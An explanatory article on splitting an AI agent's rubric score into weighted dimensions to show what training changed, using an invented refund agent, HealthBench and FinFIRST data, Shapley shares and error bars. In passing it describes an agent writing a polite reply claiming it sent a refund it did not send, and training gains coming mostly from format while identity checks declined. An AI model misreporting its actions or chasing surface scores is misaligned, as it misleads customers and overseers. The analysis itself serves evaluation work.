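# Breaking an AI Agent's Rubric Score into Dimensions to Explain What Training Changed

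## What a rubric score is made of

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work, usually with a number beside each criterion to show how much it counts. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and exams, and AI developers now use them to grade agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment, as well as by writing text. Developers also train agents on rubric scores to produce work that scores higher. When the score goes up, they want to know what has improved. Criteria usually fall into groups, such as correct results, proper use of tools and clear writing, and the score for each group gives a first indication of what changed.

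*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, split into independent units that a grader can check one at a time with reproducible results.

### An invented refund agent

One example is a customer-support agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The agent, its rubric and all its scores are invented. A customer writes that their headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent can open the order, read the shop's refund rules, send a payment and write a reply.

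The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that turns a task into actions and answers. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. Developers can run an early and a late checkpoint on the same tasks and compare the scores. A *criterion* is one checkable statement, such as "the refund equals the price the customer paid." The *judge* decides whether the agent met each criterion, and may be a person, a program or another language model. A program can compare a payment record with an invoice, but a person or a language model should judge whether a reply is courteous. A *dimension* is a named group of criteria meant to capture one aspect of the work. A *weight* is a number that sets how much a criterion or dimension counts.

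The refund agent's rubric has five dimensions, with two criteria in each:

| Dimension | Weight | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.35 | The customer received the correct amount; the order shows exactly one refund |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | The agent confirmed the customer's identity; the amount was within the limit for refunds without a manager's approval |
| Tool use | 0.15 | The agent opened the order before paying; it made no needless calls to the payment system |
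| Completeness | 0.20 | The reply states the amount; the reply says when the money will arrive |
| Format and tone | 0.10 | The reply is under 120 words; the reply is courteous |

("Policy compliance" refers to the shop's refund policy. The clash with the technical sense of "policy" is unfortunate but common.)

Each dimension's score is the share of its criteria that the agent met. Suppose the agent never confirms the customer's identity and its reply doesn't say when the money will arrive, but it meets the other eight criteria, including paying the right amount. Its dimension scores, in the order of the table, are then 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. The *weighted total*, the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.80.

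*Aggregation* is any rule that turns many verdicts into one score, such as the weighted total. The *pass-all rate*, a much stricter summary, is the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion. An agent that broke the word limit on each of 100 tasks but met every other criterion would have an average weighted total of 0.95 and a pass-all rate of zero.

### Kinds of rubric, kinds of dimension

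With a holistic rubric, the judge reads the whole refund exchange and gives it one overall score, such as 7 out of 10. An analytic rubric scores each aspect separately, which a breakdown by dimension requires. Chen and colleagues add a finer type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. The refund agent's rubric combines the last two, with atomic criteria and a separate score for each dimension.

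Scores on separate criteria may not be independent, because a judge who likes the tone of a reply may also mark its accuracy generously. Psychologists call this a halo effect. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework that tries to limit this effect by sending the judge each criterion in a separate request. The framework also allows criteria with ordered levels or unordered categories, and it lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer then has to choose how to score an abstention. Skipping the criterion removes it from the calculation, while counting it as a failure lowers the score, so two teams with identical verdicts can report different totals.

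Rubrics also differ in how far they depend on the task. The refund agent's rubric is fixed, with the same ten criteria for every request. Other rubrics are specific to one task, and one for the broken headphones might require the reply to mention the two-year guarantee. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places rubrics on a scale from general principles that apply before anyone has seen the input to a list of criteria for one particular input. A dimension of a fixed rubric contains the same criteria on every task, but with task-specific rubrics, "completeness" may cover three criteria on one task and seven different ones on the next.

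Dimensions can cover the outcome of the work, such as whether the refund was correct; the process, such as whether the agent called the right tools in a sensible order; or the presentation, meaning wording, length and layout. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it copies the refund amount from the customer's message without opening the order, it will often pay the right sum, but the method fails when a customer misremembers the price. Chen and colleagues motivate process-level rubrics with the equivalent case in reasoning tasks, a correct answer reached through a flawed argument. An agent can also open every record it should and then type the wrong figure, or write a polite, well-organised message saying it has sent a refund when it hasn't.

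The judge of an agent therefore needs more than the final reply. It needs the payment system's records to score the outcome and the log of the agent's actions to score the process. To score policy compliance in the refund rubric, the judge needs both, because it must check the payment record for whether the amount was within the limit and the log for whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity.

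### From verdicts to one number

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics most often relies on a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the sum of the weights puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a task with seven criteria and a task with twenty are comparable. In the refund rubric the weights already add up to 1 and the division changes nothing. Because each dimension's weight is split equally between its two criteria, the formula gives the same 0.80 as the sum over dimensions.

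Many rubrics list errors as well as merits, and give the errors negative weights so that an answer loses points for containing them. The formula above can then give a score greater than 1. For example, one of the sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print, for a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, has six positive criteria worth 22 points in total and one error worth −1. The weights add up to 21, so an answer with every merit and no error would score 22/21.

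Rao and Callison-Burch avoid this by dividing by the positive weights only and then clipping the result, which means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

The perfect answer now scores 22/22, and the same answer with the error scores 21/22, or about 0.95. If a rubric has only penalties, their framework starts the score at 1 and lowers it in proportion to the penalties the answer incurs. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues instead rewrote each error as a merit ("the response avoids misinformation") and gave it a positive weight, so the sum had no negative numbers.

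### HealthBench as a worked case

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is a large example of a rubric with these parts. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a language model and a member of the public or a health professional, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that the language model GPT-4.1 acts as judge.

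Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant on HealthBench, and their paper, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describes how the benchmark is scored. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, clipped to between 0 and 1. In one example, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never advised calling for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which is clipped to a score of 0.

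HealthBench calls its dimensions *axes* and assigns each criterion to one of five: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. It also groups the conversations into seven *themes*, including emergency referrals, global health and answering under uncertainty. A model's scores can be split by axis, to see which aspects of its answers are good, or by theme, to see which kinds of conversation it handles well. For the refund agent, separating broken goods from late parcels would be a split by theme.

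Unlike the refund rubric, HealthBench has no axis for tool use and no fixed weights for its axes. All five axes concern the text of a single reply. How much accuracy counts in a given conversation, for example, depends on how many points the physicians attached to accuracy criteria there.

Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across many. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes these as behaviours on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice, and uses them as a training signal. The 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion form a separate subset, HealthBench Consensus. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria in that study, about 15% were consensus criteria, and about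 30% described content that an answer should avoid.

The physicians agreed on what a good answer should do, but not always on whether a particular answer did it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on the consensus criteria and found that physicians disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion in 22.5% of cases.

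### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that, for language models, this has worked best where a program can verify the result, for example by running tests on code. Rubrics extend the method to work that no program can fully check.

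A common procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in their paper on the mathematical model DeepSeekMath. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the judge scores each one. The procedure then compares every attempt with its own group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for one implementation, gives the comparison as

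$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Attempts with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely. If all attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Some versions add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

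Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at the headphones case, with totals of 0.80, 0.55, 0.65 and 1.00. The first attempt, which skipped the identity check, still beats the average of 0.75, so training makes it more likely. In the standard form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Training therefore reinforces the correct payment and the missing identity check with the same weight. Over many groups, attempts that include the check will tend to score higher than otherwise similar attempts, so the policy can learn to make it. But a single update doesn't identify which dimension earned or lost the points.

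Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They trained it on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Larger language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the score was a weighted sum over the criteria, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so there are no verdicts on individual criteria to break down.

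Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on one short list of generic criteria for all questions, and it did worse than the policies trained with question-specific rubrics. They conclude that training needs criteria written for each question, since generic ones miss what a particular question demands. The generic list also gave every criterion equal weight, which slightly confounds the comparison. But in a separate test, removing the importance labels from specific rubrics made little difference (38.8% on a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations without the labels, 37.2% with them), so the generic list probably did worse because of the content of its criteria.

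### Keeping the parts as well as the sum

GRPO needs only one number per attempt, and a careless set-up will discard the component scores. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a documentation page for OpenEnv, shows an easy way to keep them. OpenEnv is a software framework for building the environments in which agents train. A developer writes each component of the score as a separate object and combines the objects in a container called WeightedSum, whose weights must add up to 1. Each component stores its most recent score as `last_score`, and `named_rubrics()` goes through all the components, so the training code can record every score after each attempt. The optimiser still receives only the total, so the logging doesn't affect training.

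For the refund agent, the log therefore holds five numbers per attempt beside the total. Some scores can still be missing if a rubric uses OpenEnv's Sequential container, which runs its components in order and stops with a score of zero as soon as one of them returns zero. Stopping early saves money when the later components call a language model, but an attempt that fails an early check gets no score on the later dimensions. The averages for those dimensions then cover only the attempts that passed the earlier checks.

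Hugging Face's GRPO software similarly logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, along with the weighted sum. The log shows the dimensions separately only if the developer supplied each one as its own function. The averages also don't show what happened on individual tasks. To find out which customers received a refund without an identity check, the shop's developers would need the verdict on every criterion for every attempt and the log of what the agent did.

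## Splitting a gain into the contributions of dimensions

A developer who scores an early and a late checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same rubric and weights, can divide the change in the total score among the dimensions. A dimension's *contribution* is the change in its score multiplied by its weight.

### The contribution identity

Let $S_d$ be the early checkpoint's average score on dimension $d$, $S'_d$ the late checkpoint's, and $w_d$ the weight. The two totals are

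$$T = \sum_d w_d S_d \qquad \text{and} \qquad T' = \sum_d w_d S'_d$$

The weights are the same in both sums, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$T' - T = \sum_d w_d \,(S'_d - S_d)$$

Each term on the right is one dimension's contribution, and the terms add up to the whole change. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equation for two answers to a single question, with criteria in place of dimensions. An answer that misses one required element loses exactly that criterion's weighted share of the reward. Averaging over tasks extends the equation from pairs of answers to pairs of checkpoints.

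Here are invented scores for the refund agent before and after training:

| Dimension | Weight | Early | Late | Change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 | +0.007 |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.020 |
| Tool use | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 | +0.018 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.060 |
| Format and tone | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.035 |
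| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.63 | +0.10 | +0.100 |

Completeness and format account for 0.095 of the 0.100 net gain. The most heavily weighted dimension, which covers whether customers received the right refund, hardly changed, and policy compliance fell. The format and tone score improved the most, but it contributed less than completeness because it has half the weight.

The 95% is a share of the net gain, after subtracting the loss on policy compliance. The four positive contributions add up to 0.120, and completeness and format make up 79% of that. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, a guide to this kind of calculation for economists, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) warn that contributions can mislead as proportions when some of them are negative. Reporting contributions in points is safer.

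The same arithmetic splits a dimension's contribution among its criteria. Suppose the agent confirmed the customer's identity in 75% of early attempts and 50% of late ones, while the share of payments within the limit rose from 65% to 70%. Each criterion has a weight of 0.10, so the two changes contribute −0.025 and +0.005, which add up to the −0.020 in the table. The dimension score alone would understate the decline in identity checks.

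### A check on published scores

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to test the identity on real models. FinFIRST is a set of 123 financial research questions, each worth 100 points, for agents that search the web. The points are divided among criteria in three groups: finding the raw information, verifying the sources, and computing and presenting the answer. Across all the questions, the groups are worth 7,322, 2,085 and 2,893 of the 12,300 points, which gives the weights below. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are successive releases of a language model from the company Z.ai.

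| Group | Weight | GLM-5.2 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw information | 0.595 | 69.75 | 83.11 | +7.95 |
| Source verification | 0.170 | 68.30 | 78.56 | +1.74 |
| Computation and answer | 0.235 | 54.37 | 75.77 | +5.03 |
| **Total** | 1.000 | 65.89 | 80.61 | +14.72 |

The contributions add up to the published difference. GLM-5.3 improved most at computation, by 21.4 percentage points, but raw information contributes more than half of the gain because it carries about 60% of the rubric's points. If every criterion counts equally, the gain is only 8.7 percentage points, from 70.61% to 79.32%. Each dimension's contribution therefore depends on the rubric's weights as well as on the models' performance.

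Kimi-K3, a model from another company, scores 80.83%, which is 0.22 points above GLM-5.3. It gains 1.03 points on raw information and 0.52 on computation, and loses 1.33 on source verification. These contributions in points describe the two models quite well. Converting them to shares of the difference would give useless numbers, roughly 470%, 240% and −610%.

### Rubrics that differ by task

In FinFIRST, the weight of a group varies from question to question. One sample question, about Meta's advertising revenue, gives 50 points to raw information, 20 to sources and 30 to computation. The identity still holds because Wang and colleagues calculate each group's score by dividing the total points a model earned in that group across all questions by the total points available in it.

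Averaging the dimension scores task by task would break it. Suppose completeness has a weight of 0.40 on task A and 0.10 on task B, and the agent's completeness score rises from 0.5 to 1 on A and stays at 0.5 on B. The average score rises by 0.25 and the average weight is 0.25, so their product is 0.0625. But the total rose by 0.20 on A and by nothing on B, an average of 0.10. The shortcut misses the fact that the agent improved where completeness counted most. The correct contribution multiplies first and averages afterwards:

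$$C_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_{d,t}\,(S'_{d,t} - S_{d,t})$$

where $t$ runs over the $N$ tasks.

This form also suits *OfficeTown* (2026), an office-work benchmark with 4,836 task-specific criteria, which scores each task separately and averages the task scores with equal weight. Pooling the criteria would give tasks with long rubrics more influence than they have in the published score.

All this requires each task to keep the same rubric at both checkpoints. If the rubric changes, the developer must first rescore the old attempts or find another common measure.

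### Clipping

The contributions no longer add up to the gain when a score is clipped at the floor or the ceiling. For example, the HealthBench answer about the patient with haemophilia earned −3 of 25 points, which was clipped to a score of 0. If a later checkpoint wrote the same answer but added advice at the end to call for emergency help, it would avoid the ten-point deduction and score 7/25, or 0.28. According to the identity, that criterion would contribute 10/25, or 0.40. The difference of 0.12 is the part of the original penalty that the floor had already cancelled. An answer that improved from −10 points to −3 would show no gain, because both scores would be clipped to 0.

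Clipping scores at 1 can hide losses. In the rubric from Gunjal and colleagues where a perfect answer earned 22/21, the same answer with the error earns 21/21, so both score 1 after clipping. Dividing by the positive weights alone prevents this.

Floors are common in agent benchmarks. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional projects with several stages, uses positive and negative weights and clips the result to between 0 and 100. *SQBench* (2026), which tests agents in production workflows, subtracts a risk penalty from a completion score and sets negative results to zero. The remedy is to log the score before clipping, split the gain in that score, and add a line for the effect of clipping. In the haemophilia case, the breakdown would be +0.40 for the emergency criterion and −0.12 for clipping.

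### Missing dimensions and missing answers

Some criteria don't apply to every task. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades spreadsheets that agents build, has 93 criteria that apply to all tasks and 36 that apply only under certain conditions. The universal criteria have 77% of the weight when all the criteria apply. On a task where no conditional criterion applied, each universal criterion would count 1.3 times as much. This isn't a problem if the same criteria apply at both checkpoints, since the formula above allows the weights to vary by task.

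The problem is worse when the set of criteria depends on what the agent did. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, recalculates the weights for each attempt over the criteria that apply to it. Rao and Callison-Burch's option of skipping a criterion that the judge can't assess has the same effect. Suppose the early refund agent fails both policy-compliance criteria and meets all the others, for a total of 0.80. The late agent behaves identically, but its log is incomplete, so the judge abstains on policy compliance. With that dimension skipped, the total is 0.80/0.80 = 1, a rise of 0.20 with no change in the agent's behavior.

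A developer can avoid this by comparing only criteria that received a verdict at both checkpoints and reporting how many dropped out. They can also keep the denominator fixed and count missing verdicts as failures. *OfficeTown* does this for criteria that the judge can't assess, though it excludes those that don't apply. Wang and colleagues do it for entire missing answers, but this allowed one technical failure to change which of two models ranked higher. GLM-5.3 returned no valid result on one of the 123 questions, and the zero lowered its score in every group that the question covered. Without that question, its total would be 81.27%, above Kimi-K3's 80.83% instead of below it.

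### A changed mix of tasks

Suppose the refund agent scores 0.80 on late parcels and 0.40 on broken goods at both checkpoints. If the share of late parcels in the test rises from half to three quarters, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.70 although the agent is no better at either. This can easily happen in training logs because each step usually uses a fresh batch of tasks, so some of the movement in a dimension's curve comes from the change in tasks.

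When both the mix and the agent have changed, their effects are hard to separate. Suppose the late agent scores 0.90 on late parcels and 0.20 on broken goods. With the old mix, the agent's own change is worth 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. With the new mix, it is worth 0.075 − 0.05 = +0.025. Whether the agent improved therefore depends on which mix the developer takes as the reference. Economists have the same problem when they divide the gap between two groups' average wages into a part explained by the groups' characteristics and a remainder. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion.

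Averaging the two answers gives −0.0125 and hides their disagreement. It is better to run both checkpoints on the same tasks, or at least to fix the share of each kind of task in advance. *SQBench* uses fixed weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for its three layers of tasks in its main score, and also reports a simple average over all 220 tasks.

### Pass-all rates

The pass-all rate has no weights to multiply by. A smaller invented rubric has two statistically independent criteria: the reply states the amount, and it is courteous. Training raises the share of replies that state the amount from 0.5 to 0.8, and the share that are courteous from 0.4 to 0.5. The pass-all rate rises from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

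How much of the 0.20 comes from each criterion depends on which change the calculation makes first:

| Order of changes | Stating the amount | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, then courtesy | 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08 |
| Courtesy, then amount | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.135 | 0.065 |

Stating the amount more often raises the pass-all rate only when the reply is also courteous, and 40% of replies are courteous before training and 50% after. The contribution of stating the amount therefore depends on whether we count its change before or after the change in courtesy. Neither order is better justified, so a natural solution is to average the contributions from the two orders.

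That average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general method on it for splitting statistics such as measures of inequality. With $n$ criteria, the share of criterion $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{Q} \frac{|Q|!\,(n-|Q|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(Q \cup \{j\}) - v(Q)\big]$$

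where $Q$ runs over every set of criteria that leaves out $j$, $|Q|$ is the number of criteria in the set, and $v(Q)$ is the pass-all rate with the criteria in $Q$ at their late values and the rest at their early ones. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the criteria in $Q$ come before $j$.

Audoly and colleagues list four properties that only the Shapley rule combines. The shares add up to the whole change, they don't depend on a chosen order of the factors, a factor that never affects the result gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of results are the same weighted sum of each result's shares. When the total score is a weighted sum of the dimension scores, every order gives the same shares, and each dimension's Shapley share is its weight times the change in its score.

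The calculation needs $2^n$ values of $v$. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), an economic study of the growth of services, applies it to six components, so it needs 64 evaluations for each country and outcome. The refund rubric has ten criteria and would need 1,024 evaluations. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, each task has 4 to 13 criteria and would need at most 8,192. If the criteria differ by task, the developer can treat the dimensions as the players and count a dimension as passed when the agent meets every criterion in it. Five dimensions would need only 32 evaluations.

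Multiplying pass rates is correct only if the criteria are independent, and they are often far from independent. Kimi-K3 meets 84.45% of FinFIRST's 701 criteria, which average 5.7 per question. If the criteria were independent and every question had the average number, it would meet all of them on about 38% of questions. It actually does so on 59%, so its failures are concentrated on fewer questions than they would be under independence. The developer should therefore calculate $v(Q)$ from the verdicts themselves. For each task, the developer combines the late attempt's verdicts on some criteria with the early attempt's verdicts on the rest, and then counts the tasks on which all the combined verdicts are passes.

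No agent ever produced those mixed results. *Two Types of Tertiarization* describes its own shares as accounting allocations rather than estimates of causes, and the same caution applies to the shares here.

Shapley shares can differ greatly from contributions to the weighted total. The refund agent described earlier met every criterion except the word limit, so its pass-all rate was zero. If training fixes the word limit, the pass-all rate rises to 1 and the word limit gets all the credit, but it contributes only 0.05 to the weighted total. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reduces this problem by requiring a pass only on the criteria it labels crux or critical. It also calculates a weighted reward that gives partial credit.

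Mandatory criteria need the same treatment, because they multiply the score. In *Bank-World*, failing any mandatory requirement sets the reward to zero. Suppose the identity check were mandatory for the refund agent. On one task, the early attempt skips the check and scores 0.60 on everything else, while the late attempt passes it and scores 0.90 on everything else. The reward rises from 0 to 0.90. The check adds 0.60 if it changes first and 0.90 if it changes last, so its share is the average, 0.75, which leaves 0.15 for the rest of the work.

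### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

The contributions are exact for the attempts that the judge scored, but another set of customers would have given different numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population and recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question. For a dimension, let $\delta_t$ be the late score minus the early score on task $t$, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these differences. The standard error, which measures how much $\bar\delta$ would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another, is

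$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

With fixed weights, multiplying by $w_d$ gives the standard error of the contribution.

Using the same tasks for both checkpoints cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Scores from checkpoints of one training run should be more strongly correlated than that. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

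Suppose the developers tested the refund agent on 100 tasks, and the differences in policy compliance had a standard deviation of 0.45. The standard error is 0.045, and a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.10 runs from −0.19 to −0.01. For outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the interval runs from −0.06 to +0.10, so the data are compatible with either a modest fall in correct refunds or a sizeable improvement.

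The hundred tasks produce a thousand verdicts per checkpoint, but verdicts on the same task are not independent, because an agent that opens the wrong order may fail several criteria at once. Rao and Callison-Burch faced this problem when they tested whether worked examples helped a judge grade chemistry answers. Of 819 verdicts, 54 improved and 32 got worse. A test that treated the verdicts as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02, but they chose not to run one because each student's answer had received several verdicts. Ignoring such grouping can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping.

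The formula above avoids the mistake, since it uses one difference per task. For clipped scores or Shapley shares, which have no such simple formula, the developer can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, take all the verdicts from both checkpoints.
3. Recalculate every contribution.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each dimension.

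*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. If the refund tasks included ten versions of the headphones case, the developer should draw all ten together. The study also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. The developer could test the whole procedure with little effort by running the early refund agent twice and breaking down the difference in scores.

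### Noise from attempts, judges and training runs

An agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Sida Wang found that in paired comparisons, this variation between attempts usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions. Several attempts per task can therefore make a breakdown much more precise. In one example, he compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference is 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raises the difference to 3.5 standard errors. But his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and he notes that the findings may not extend to other kinds of evaluation.

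The judge adds noise too, and a dimension has fewer verdicts than the total to average it out. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of a weighted total is the variance of one verdict divided by

$$M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The effective number of criteria is about 8.5 for the ten-criterion refund rubric and 2 for a dimension with two equally weighted criteria, so the judge's random error has about twice the standard deviation on such a dimension as on the total. Errors that the judge makes consistently don't average out.

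None of this covers the randomness of training. The random seed is the number that determines a training run's sequence of random choices, and changing it can shift scores on many tasks at once. Resampling tasks from a single run won't reveal this. Sida Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found significant differences more often than chance would predict on one benchmark and less often on another. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise by training several models with the same settings, averaging the last few checkpoints of each, and taking the standard deviation across models. Because this takes a lot of compute, it proposes using the variation among the final checkpoints of one run instead, but that can't show whether another run would have reached different scores.

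The number of training runs the developers need depends on what they want to know. If they plan to deploy this refund agent, one run is enough to check whether its policy compliance fell. If they want to know whether their training method lowers compliance, they should train with several seeds and break down each run. Compliance contributions of −0.020, −0.004 and +0.010 from three runs would give little reason to think the method lowers compliance.

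### Testing many dimensions

A developer who looks at enough dimensions will find one that seems to have changed. If nothing really changed, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. HealthBench's five axes and seven themes form 35 combinations, and one or two of them would look significant by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the refund agent's five dimensions would need a p-value of 1% or less. In the example with 100 tasks, the fall in policy compliance has a p-value of about 2.6% and is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results, and its threshold for the fourth-smallest of five p-values is 4%. The fall would therefore still be significant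 if three of the other dimensions had smaller p-values, as completeness, format and tool use probably would.

For a shop that might be paying refunds to impostors, missing a real decline is probably worse than a false alarm. Before training, the developers could name policy compliance as the one dimension they will test for harm, so they wouldn't need to correct for the other four. Or they could run more tasks. With 400, the standard error would halve, and a fall of the same size would easily pass either test.

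Choosing among checkpoints is also a form of multiple testing. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on rubric scores, evaluated ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, and reported the best. Its average score was 0.795, up from 0.756 before training (p = 0.032, which they describe as unadjusted for the selection). When they generated new answers from both models and used a different judge, the gain shrank to 0.023 (p = 0.243). Because the answers and the judge changed at the same time, the comparison can't show which reduced the gain, or how much of the original gain was luck. A developer can avoid the selection problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and calculating the contributions on another.

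## What published breakdowns of training gains report

A developer who trains a model on rubric scores has a verdict on every criterion, so they could publish a full breakdown of the gain. Most studies published in 2026 instead report the total score before and after training, and describe what changed using example transcripts or scores on different kinds of task.

### Criteria sorted by keyword

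Rao and Callison-Burch report the closest thing to a breakdown by dimension, for the run whose best checkpoint raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on part of AdvancedIF, Meta's test of whether models follow complicated instructions. That part has 402 single-message prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. They used 321 prompts for training and the other 81 for evaluation, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses in both.

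The researchers sorted the criteria into categories by keyword to see what had improved. By the selected checkpoint, scores had risen most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria on content and facts. The made-up scores in the refund agent example follow a similar pattern, with a large gain in format and tone and hardly any in outcome.

The evidence for the pattern is thin. Each checkpoint's category scores come from eight attempts at each of four prompts. Four prompts have about 30 criteria in total, so some categories may contain only a few. If the prompts also changed between checkpoints, some of the change in scores came from the different tasks. Sorting criteria by keyword can also introduce errors. For example, "the table gives the correct price of each item" could end up under format because it mentions a table. Rao and Callison-Burch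 call the analysis exploratory.

They also tested the model on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Scores rose or held steady on eight of its nine types of instruction, with the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points, in punctuation, but the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). A clear improvement would have supported the finding on format without relying on a language model's judgment.

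The choice of checkpoint affects the breakdown as well as the total. The model scored best at step 25 and then got worse, and by step 45 its average score on the 81 prompts was 0.629. Anyone breaking down the change at step 45 would have had to explain a loss of 0.127. Even the gain at step 25 depends on which answers are scored and which judge scores them. In the original evaluation, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. When GPT-5.4-mini judged fresh answers from both models, the number rose only from 25 to 26.

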